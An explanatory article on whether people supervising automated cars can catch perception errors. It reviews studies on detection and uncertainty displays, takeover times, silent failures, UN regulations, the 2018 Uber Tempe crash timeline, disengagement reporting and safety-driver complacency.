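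*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test with remote assistants in mind, found no benefit from such displays. In an online experiment, 114 members of the public each watched seven simulated front-camera videos in which an automated car came to a safe stop, for instance because of roadworks or a crowd of pedestrians. One group saw plain video, while the others saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, solid colouring of their pixels, or both. The paper calls this colouring "saliency mapping", but it marked whole objects by class and did not show which pixels influenced a decision.

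Average scores for understanding and predictability were between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5 in all four groups. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust, or in situation awareness in any of the seven scenes. An overall test found a small difference in complacency (a relaxed attitude towards monitoring the system), but no pair of groups differed significantly. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because complacency with pixel colouring is the lowest of the four groups in the paper's discussion but the highest in its results table.

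These results don't show that boxes are useless to remote assistants, because the participants saw a perfect detector and had no missed or phantom objects to catch. They also made no decisions and only answered questionnaires. Brandt and colleagues suspect that the scenes were too easy for the graphics to be useful, and they cite other research in which visual aids improved situation awareness in fog or rain. An assistant who can see a pedestrian clearly on video gains little from a correct box around her, but a missing or misplaced box would show the assistant that the car had made a mistake.

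### Uncertainty displays and safer takeovers

The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from displays that show how uncertain the whole system is, without identifying individual objects. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers in a simulator a symbol of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the car's speed towards it). They also knew more about the automation's fallibility and trusted the automation more.

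Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a more detailed display in 2013, with 59 drivers in a simulator set in snow. Seven bars on the instrument panel showed how well the automation could cope. Drivers who had the bars took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less than drivers without the bars did. The two studies had similar results for takeovers but different results for trust, which is a good reason not to treat a change in trust as a sign of safer supervision.

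The most informative of these experiments is in *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019). Thirty-four people rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway at 70 miles an hour while searching for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. For half the people, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, when the fog was at its worst, the car approached a stopped vehicle and, 7 seconds before a collision, prompted the person to take over.

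| Average result | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| First steering or pedal input after the request | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences are statistically significant. If the car were still approaching at 70 miles an hour, the shortest times to collision would correspond to gaps of about 87 and 51 metres. The third difference isn't significant, so the display probably helped mainly by preparing people better rather than by making them react faster.

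Eye tracking supports that explanation. In the 40 seconds before the request, when the heartbeat was at its fastest, drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the previous 40 seconds, and 22 points less on the tablet task. Drivers without the display didn't change where they looked. The researchers also froze the simulation midway, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic. The display group answered more of these questions correctly, which is better evidence of awareness than a self-rating.

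The display also made drivers' trust better calibrated. Drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, while the others' trust didn't vary with visibility. All the drivers could see the fog, but apparently only those with the display connected it to the car's reliability.

This experiment doesn't show that the display would help when the car fails to detect its own mistake. Kunze and colleagues set the heartbeat directly from the fog, so it always sped up when conditions got worse, and the car alerted the driver to the problem with a takeover request. A real system calculates its own uncertainty, which can be low even when it misses a pedestrian on the road. In that case the heartbeat would stay slow, no takeover request would come, and a driver who had learned to rely on the display might be looking at the tablet.

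### Why a missed object is hard to see

If the screen shows a phantom object, such as a car in the next lane, the driver can look at that lane and see that it is empty. A misclassified object still appears on the screen for the driver to check, but the mistake is a little harder to spot because the driver must also compare the displayed shape with the real object.

When the car misses an object, nothing on the screen prompts the driver to look for it. The driver has to check each person and vehicle on the road against the display and notice that one is missing. As an invented example, suppose there are ten road users ahead and the screen shows nine. If each comparison takes half a second, a full check takes 5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 65 metres. By then, the traffic has moved and the check is out of date.

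Even a driver who notices that a pedestrian is missing from the display may notice too late for it to help. A driver who has already seen the pedestrian can brake without checking the screen, and learns from the missing shape only that the car may not brake by itself. If the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, a display that omits the pedestrian doesn't help. It could even do harm, because an empty lane on the screen can seem to confirm a hurried glance at the road.

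Woide and colleagues designed an experiment to study trust, but it also illustrates the problem. In their simulator, an automated car overtook slower vehicles in fog that limited visibility to 50 metres. Some of the 28 participants had a bird's-eye display that showed oncoming traffic beyond the fog. When it showed a vehicle, the driver could confirm that the display was right once that vehicle emerged. Other drivers had the same display on a road with no oncoming traffic, so it showed an empty lane, which they couldn't verify.

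Drivers who could verify the display trusted the car more and rejected fewer of its overtaking manoeuvres. Drivers who couldn't verify it gave worse ratings for trust and conflict than drivers with no display. Each group had only seven people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. But the difference makes sense, because with both vehicles travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, an oncoming car that the display had missed would emerge from the fog less than a second before the two met.

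Drivers in this experiment could confirm the display only when it correctly showed a vehicle, and each confirmation gave them reason to trust it the next time it showed an empty lane. The simulated radar never missed anything, so their growing trust was justified. With a real detector, a run of correct detections could make a driver less suspicious just before a miss. The display never showed nonexistent vehicles, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so undermines trust, although Jansen and colleagues cite it when they argue that it does.

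### Do people notice the errors anyway?

Some people notice the car's mistakes when they see a display of what it perceives. Half of the 50 participants in Jansen and colleagues' three-day study left written comments, and 10 of those 25 complained about errors in the display. One said a "statue was indicated as a person". Another noticed that the overlay had missed several people at a bus stop and had identified a man on a moped only near the end. Someone also saw it mark lights as signs at night. The comments covered phantom objects and misclassifications as well as missed objects, although nobody had asked the participants to look for errors.

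The comments show that viewers can notice a missed object, but not how often they do. The researchers didn't report how many errors each video contained, and people who chose to comment may have been more attentive than the rest. The participants also had an easier task than a supervising driver, because they only had to watch a video. Some of the errors they reported may have come to mind well after a driver would have needed to act.

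The type of display probably helped too. The colouring lay directly over the real scene, so an uncoloured pedestrian could stand out beside coloured ones without viewers comparing two pictures. Colley and colleagues designed their 2021 overlay for this reason, arguing that it conveys uncertainty directly because only detected objects are coloured. This works best when the detector colours most of a crowd and misses one person. If the only pedestrian on the street is uncoloured, there is no coloured one nearby to make the omission noticeable. The colours could even draw viewers' attention to the people the car has already detected.

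A direct test would insert a known number of errors into a display and count both how many of them people report and how many false reports they make. For example, a viewer who reports 8 of 20 missed pedestrians and 10 of 200 correctly marked ones has caught 40% of the misses, but more than half of the reports are wrong. The test would also need a comparison group without the display, because some people would see the danger and prepare to brake anyway. The experiments by Colley, Jansen, Brandt and Kunze and their colleagues didn't take these measurements, so their results on trust and awareness can't show whether displays help people spot the car's mistakes.

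Designers also have to balance showing errors against making a display tolerable. In the 2021 study, Colley and colleagues kept the flicker that appears when a network changes its classification of an object, because it reveals uncertainty. Viewers disliked it. In the three-day study, 9 of the 25 commenters complained about excessive colour or flashing, and one reported headaches. Smoothing the display would make it more pleasant but would hide instability that might warn a driver. In Tempe, a display that showed each change in the Uber software's classification could have warned the operator, if she had been looking at it, while a smoothed one might have shown a steady but wrong shape.

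### Time spent looking at the display

Checking a screen takes attention away from other things. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. That is about 7 seconds of every minute, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 225 metres. These drivers also reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. They disliked having to check repeatedly for changes, and the researchers doubt that people would do so for long in a car that usually drives safely.

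The heartbeat was a single number with a simple animation. A drawing of the street takes longer to read, and checking it for a missed object means looking back and forth between the screen and the road. A supervising driver must be ready to brake, so a full comparison is a poor use of their time. They should usually look at the road first and glance at the display only occasionally to get a sense of what the car tends to miss.

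Head-up displays reduce the problem by putting information in the driver's forward view. In the 2021 simulation, people rated the mental demand of the two windscreen overlays at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 20, and one of the tablet versions at 7.4. Adding road signs made the tablet harder to use and the windscreen overlay easier. This fits the idea that matching a separate picture to the road is hard, and gets harder with each added object. But the participants watched videos of the whole scene, so the ratings don't show how quickly a real driver would notice a hazard.

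Current technology cannot match the overlays in those videos. The virtual image in Volkswagen's head-up display measures 217 by 88 millimetres, according to the 2022 paper, which is too small to mark a pedestrian at the edge of the windscreen. A display that covers the whole windscreen must also keep each mark aligned with the real object as the driver's head moves. If a mark slips from one pedestrian to the next, the display shows a perception error that the car did not make.

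A head-up display can distract drivers, because they may be looking ahead but reading a message instead of watching the traffic behind it. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tests three ways to guide people's gaze back to the road when they are using the display for a non-driving activity but remain responsible for taking over.

Other designs don't require the driver to look at a display. Kunze and colleagues later tried a light strip at the edge of the driver's vision and a vibrating seat. According to Omeiza and colleagues, this approach reduced workload and improved takeovers. But a vibration can only make a driver look up; it can't show what the car has misread. The warning also depends on the software registering uncertainty, which it may not do when it misses a pedestrian completely.

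## How much time does a person in the driver's seat need?

A driver needs time to correct a car that has misread the road, however they learn of the mistake. The driver must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and move their hands or feet. The car then needs some distance to slow down or change direction.

### A pedestrian the car has missed

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The distance it needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. If it normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it starts about 32 metres before the pedestrian. Full braking at 7 m/s² needs only about 14 metres. (The braking rates are illustrative, and the sums leave no gap in front of the pedestrian.)

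If the car has missed the pedestrian, it passes the 32-metre point without slowing. A driver who notices the mistake only because the car fails to brake has about 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to react. The table shows what happens if full braking starts later than that.

| Delay before full braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0 (stops just short) |
| 1.5 s | 21 km/h |
| 1.8 s | 35 km/h |
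| 2.0 s | 41 km/h |
| 2.3 s | 50 km/h |

These delays start when the car should have begun to brake, but no driver can tell instantly that it hasn't. Comfortable braking builds up gradually, and the driver may not know exactly where the car usually begins to brake. A driver who waits half a second to be sure has 0.8 seconds left for everything else.

For other speeds and braking rates, the time available is:

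time = (v/2) × (1/a_normal − 1/a_full)

A car that normally brakes at 2 m/s² would give the driver 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h, because it would start braking earlier and the driver could see sooner that it had failed to. At 30 km/h, with the original braking rates, the driver would have only 0.8 seconds, although a collision would be less severe.

A display that revealed the misreading at 60 metres would give the driver about 3.3 seconds, assuming the driver was looking at it then and noticed at once that the pedestrian was missing from it. A driver watching the road could also brake at 60 metres, but the car stops correctly for most pedestrians, so doing this every time would mean constantly overriding it. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses two of those 3.3 seconds.

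### How quickly people respond to an alert

In most takeover research, people sit in a simulator while the car drives itself, and researchers time how long they take to brake, steer or press a button after an alert to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

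Much of that range reflects how much time people had. Average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or researchers had told people to react as fast as possible. It was 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or one was at least 15 seconds away. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

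When nothing is urgent, drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task. Takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. People with the distracting task were slower and varied more. An average is therefore a poor guide to when every driver will be back in control, though the slowest time doesn't show that anyone needed that long.

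Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when the experiment allowed 3 seconds, and in 3.04 seconds when it allowed 7. So people can respond faster when they have to, but several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers who responded quickly under pressure also braked or steered dangerously hard.

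Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
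| Audible request, compared with visual only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer studies. The large effect of a handheld device is consistent with other work by Zhang's group, in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Age had no clear effect, even between groups with average ages of 20 and 70.

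Laboratory averages may be optimistic, partly because many participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, while a driver on the road may meet a particular failure only once. The averages also leave out people who never responded, and only five of the studies used a real car.

Suppose that drivers responding to the missed pedestrian take 2.25 seconds on average, as in the urgent experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, a figure invented for this example. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of drivers would act within 1.3 seconds and about 90% within 3.3 seconds. Even with the extra two seconds, one driver in ten would act too late for full braking to stop the car in time. These estimates are optimistic, because most of the urgent experiments included an alert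 and the times were measured only to the driver's first input, which may not be full braking.

### Getting a grip on the traffic again

Drivers can touch the brake before they understand what is happening around them. For a pedestrian straight ahead, braking may be enough. If the right response is to change lanes, they also need to know what is beside and behind them. Zhang and colleagues summarised two earlier reviews of how much time this takes. One concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. The other considered 10 seconds adequate, but noted that this depended on the driver's state and the situation. Kunze and colleagues gave people who were searching for targets on a tablet 7 seconds, which was barely enough by those standards.

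*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports later experiments with real vehicles, on a test track and on public roads, in which a hidden person simulated the automation. All the drivers responded to the takeover requests. They looked at the instrument panel, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied from person to person. But for up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary manual driving.

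Part of the reason is that the request itself makes people look at the instrument panel to find out what they need to do. Time spent looking at the road is only a rough measure of awareness, because drivers can look at something without taking it in. But it suggests that regaining normal attention can take several times as long as regaining control. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

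Pipkorn found the effects of automated driving less severe than simulator studies had suggested. Drivers in her study generally performed about as well as in manual driving if the request to take over came before the hazard appeared. This supports early alerts, which are possible only when the system can predict the need for help.

### When no alert comes

In a silent failure, no alert marks the start of the driver's response time. The driver has to notice the hazard and also conclude that the car isn't going to deal with it. With an alert, the driver knows immediately that the car won't deal with the hazard, without having to judge what it has perceived.

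In the meta-analysis, comparisons within studies found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds. These are more reliable than the overall averages, which were 2.75 seconds for takeovers with a request and 2.40 for those without. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request, and these were more common in studies of Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. Leaving out people who never responded also matters more when nothing prompts them to respond.

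*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation than when driving manually, and with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most drivers responded to hazards proactively. According to the study, an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian may have been due to chance. The delay in acting was more consistent, so getting drivers to look at the hazard sooner may not remove that delay.

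The best-known evidence is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which Volvo's engineers ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. For 30 minutes, each person supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly while following another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane.

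The first experiment tested 30 people who had received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically. Only six people steered to avoid the obstacle, and only one of them did so before the braking began.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the 76 drivers had to act. The researchers tried hard to keep them engaged. In the second experiment, 16 people read a manual explaining their responsibility to supervise, and messages appeared if they looked away for too long. In the third, 60 people had half an hour of training, during which they were explicitly warned that the system did not detect objects on the road. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

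| Preparation | Obstacle | Hands-on-wheel reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders got people to watch the road and hold the wheel, but they didn't prevent crashes. Of the 30 drivers who received hands-on-wheel reminders, nine crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel beforehand. With 15 or 16 people in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that holding the wheel helped, though they don't show that it makes things worse.

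Having seen the car fail earlier didn't solve the problem either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers didn't stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

The drivers saw the obstacle but, according to Victor and colleagues, expected the car to brake or steer round it, as it had handled everything else. One driver said, "I trusted the car." Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced them more than their training.

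Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it. The vehicle in front then hid it until it swerved, when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away. In the third experiment, drivers typically showed a first sign of surprise around 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle but didn't start to steer until about 1.5 seconds before it. The obstacle was out of sight for much of the time in between, but the gap still shows how long a driver can be aware of something unusual without acting.

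Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Low-trust drivers started to steer 1.91 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.10 seconds for high-trust drivers. About half of those who crashed never steered. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake will wait until an obstacle looks larger before treating it as a problem. By then there may be no time left for the remaining steps.

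Expectation may not explain everything. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the vehicle in front swerved, although their eyes were pointed towards it when it first came into view. They may have looked without seeing it, which Victor and colleagues discuss but consider less likely. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so those who had just hit something may have reported high trust to explain the crash.

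The setting probably affected the results too. There was no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and some people said that hitting one in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. On a real road, more people might have acted. But the crashes probably didn't happen mainly because a rubbish bag seemed harmless, since people hit the inflatable car at almost the same rate (8 of 30) as the bag (13 of 46).

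The people in these experiments had an easier task in one respect than most supervising drivers, because they had learned in training what type of object the car couldn't detect. Pipkorn and colleagues call this kind of missed detection an "unprompted system limitation", and use "silent failure" only for a system that isn't working as intended. The two are the same for a driver approaching the obstacle, because in both cases the car gives no warning and doesn't brake. A driver whose car normally detects pedestrians has even less reason to expect it to miss one.

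In Pipkorn's later work, an automated system issued a takeover request before the same kind of event, and nobody crashed. The alert wasn't the only difference from the earlier experiments. The system took full responsibility until it handed control back, so these drivers were driving manually by the time they met the obstacle and had no reason to wait for the car to act. The drivers who crashed in the earlier experiments shared control with a car that seemed able to manage without them.

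### What the rules ask of the driver and the car

The legal counterpart of the takeover request is the transition demand in UN Regulation 157. Under the UN rules that Pipkorn describes, the car must bring itself to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request. This safeguard is sensible because research on alerts shows that some people take far longer than average to respond and a few don't respond at all. However, a silent failure triggers neither the request nor the stop.

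For driver assistance, the main safeguard is driver engagement, for which UN Regulation 171 sets requirements. This approach can catch a misreading that the system hasn't detected, because a person is watching the real road. Victor and colleagues' results show its weakness. Nine of their 30 drivers crashed, even though reminders appeared after 5 seconds with hands off the wheel, with a sound after 10. Those reminders were stricter than the European rules that Pipkorn and colleagues described in 2021, which required a visual warning after 15 seconds and an audible one after 30. A car can check where a driver's hands and eyes are much more easily than it can check whether the driver expects to have to brake.

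The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved new rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN regulation among them, which countries would use to approve vehicles for sale, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do so, and the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

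The draft sets a standard for the car's driving as a whole. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". A car that hits a pedestrian whom such a driver would have seen and avoided fails that standard, whether or not its software detected a problem. In this sense the regulation covers misreadings that the system hasn't detected, and makes the manufacturer responsible for them instead of the person in the driver's seat.

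How well this works will depend on how manufacturers and authorities find such misreadings. According to an official account reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring of vehicles in service. Testing and a good safety case can reduce how often cars fail to detect objects. Monitoring can lead to a software fix after a crash or a near miss, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, its data may show no sign of the error.

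A parallel draft of a global technical regulation also covers the safety of interactions between the user and the system, according to a US government outline in the Federal Register. Better interaction could give people clearer and earlier requests when the system detects that it has reached its limits, but it would not produce a request when the system fails without detecting the failure.

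## Have drivers and safety drivers caught misreadings on public roads?

Drivers and safety drivers regularly correct self-driving software on public roads, but the errors they miss usually become public only after a crash. The 2018 crash in Tempe is the best-documented example of a missed error because investigators had the software's record of the scene and a video of where the operator was looking.

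### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber's test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a lit road at night. The woman was pushing her bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
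|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
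| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it, and treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Each time the software changed an object's class, it also discarded the movement history that could have shown the object was crossing the road.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's designers had not programmed the software to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

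With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to pass to the right of the object, the direction the woman was walking. With 1.2 seconds left, that plan was no longer possible, and the one-second hold on braking began.

Braking at once instead of holding would have helped only a little, because Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the SUV would still have hit her at 32 to 35 miles an hour instead of 39. Before the hold began, the misreadings had already taken up the four seconds in which ordinary braking would have worked.

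Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over a conflicting one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

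### What the operator could see

The tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's progress along it, and let her tag unusual events. The NTSB's description of the tablet doesn't mention any display of detected objects or their classes, so she could not have learned from it that the software kept changing its classification of the hazard. The first alert about the hazard came 0.2 seconds before impact, and until then she could discover the misreading only by looking at the road.

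The safety driver looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but it recorded no interaction at that time, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

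The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, with the woman in plain view. Investigators calculated that the SUV would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. Their estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop, even though a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. With that correction, the operator had about 2.6 seconds.

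That isn't much time, given the average of 2.25 seconds in the urgent experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, most of which included an alert. An attentive operator might have started reacting earlier, since she had a clear view of the woman from the first radar detection onward, but drivers in a curve don't usually look that far outside their lane.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She then tagged the event on the tablet and turned the automation back on. Her job also included spotting errors that produced no alert, which she did not do that evening.

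### What Uber knew about its operators

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to counter complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

Uber could have caught the problem earlier. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Because supervisors mostly checked operators already under suspicion, these checks don't show how many others were using their phones.

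Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so an operator could receive it without the company measuring how well she watched the road. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager.

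### What disengagement reports leave out

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. In the mid-2010s, companies testing in California began reporting disengagements to the state each year if the technology had failed or the test driver had needed to take over for safety. News reports often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

This measure leaves out misreadings that nobody noticed. Suppose two test fleets each drive 100,000 miles, and the software makes 100 dangerous misreadings in each. Drivers in the first fleet catch 80 of them, and drivers in the second catch 30. The first company reports a disengagement every 1,250 miles and the second one every 3,333 miles. The second company's software looks much better, although the only difference is that its drivers were less attentive. (These figures are invented.)

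Disengagement counts can also make software look worse than it is. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have managed, and drivers testing on busy streets have more reasons to take over. Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Uber asked its operators to make a similar distinction on a tablet, with one icon for potentially hazardous takeovers and another for those prompted by odd but harmless behaviour.

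The Tempe drive shows how little a count of disengagements can reveal. The operator correctly handled one that the software announced, and she caused another by grabbing the wheel just before impact. In between, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, but those changes would not have added to the count.

To find misreadings that drivers missed, a company has to examine ordinary drives as well as interventions. It can run a slower, more accurate detector over the recorded sensor data, then compare the results with the object list that the car used at the time. The comparison reveals a misreading only if the second detector does not make the same mistake.

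### Replaying a takeover in simulation

When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done next. Developers estimate it by replaying the event in a simulator. They load the recorded scene up to the takeover, remove the driver's steering or braking, and let the software continue driving. The simulator then calculates whether the car would have hit anything and, if so, at what speed.

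Simulation becomes harder when the simulated car departs from the recorded path. In the recording, a cyclist might have swerved because the safety driver braked. If the software keeps going, the simulator needs a model of how the cyclist would have reacted. Developers can run many versions with slightly different behaviour, as Volvo did for the pedestrian's walking speed and direction, and report how many end in a collision.

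A replay also has to reproduce the misreading. If the simulator gives the planner the true position of every road user, the simulated car will have the position of anyone the real car missed, and the driver's correction will look unnecessary. Developers have to feed the recorded sensor data back through the same version of the perception software, and generate realistic new data once the car's viewpoint changes. Uber instead replayed the Tempe crash with a newer version of its software, to test whether its changes would have worked. The simulated car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

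The strongest public evidence that safety drivers prevent crashes comes from simulating what would have happened if they had not taken over. In 2020, Waymo published results for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and Waymo estimated from simulations that the operators prevented another 29. Errors by other road users played a part in nearly all of these events, so the operators were often protecting the car from someone else's mistake rather than correcting a misreading.

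A low crash count can be weak evidence of good supervision. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and two were vandalism. In one of the other two, a test car struck a bent bollard. In the other, an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. No one could have learned from that crash record that the software couldn't anticipate someone crossing away from a crosswalk, or that an operator was watching television. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a test programme can cover several million miles with poor supervision and still have no deaths.

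### Can training keep someone watching?

Safety drivers have advantages over ordinary customers. Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, including practice on a closed course, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. They were paid to watch, worked under written rules and knew the software was experimental.

Safety drivers also face a problem that training doesn't remove. The NTSB reviewed research from aviation, industrial control rooms and other fields and found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. If a test car needs its operator to intervene once every 5,000 miles and the operator covers 100 miles a shift, the operator waits 50 shifts on average for a failure. If engineers make these failures ten times rarer, the average wait grows to 500 shifts, or about two years of work. The operator then gets almost no practice and has little reason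 to expect a failure on any given day. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", referring to monitoring automation for failures.

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had seen the same thing in 2013, when it filmed employees using a highway driving system they were supposed to supervise. Some napped, put on makeup or used their phones at speeds of up to 56 miles an hour. The company gave up on products that relied on a person to take over in an emergency. The employees were volunteers, not professional safety drivers, so the test is better evidence about customers than about trained crews.

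A second person in the car might help. Uber used two operators until the autumn of 2017, when it gave the driver a simpler tablet and eliminated the second operator's job, partly to run more cars. The NTSB criticised the change because it removed a possible second observer and a reminder to the driver to pay attention, while giving the remaining operator an extra task that required looking away from the road. According to Fortune (2019), General Motors' affiliate Cruise was using two people per car.

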